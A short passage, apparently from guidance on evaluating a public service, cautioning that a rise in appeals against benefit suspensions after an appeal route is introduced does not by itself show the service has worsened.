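The office should also decide in advance how to interpret the number of appeals. If 90 people appeal against their suspensions in the first six months, a manager might compare that with the previous total of zero and conclude that the service has got worse, even though claimants had no way to appeal before.
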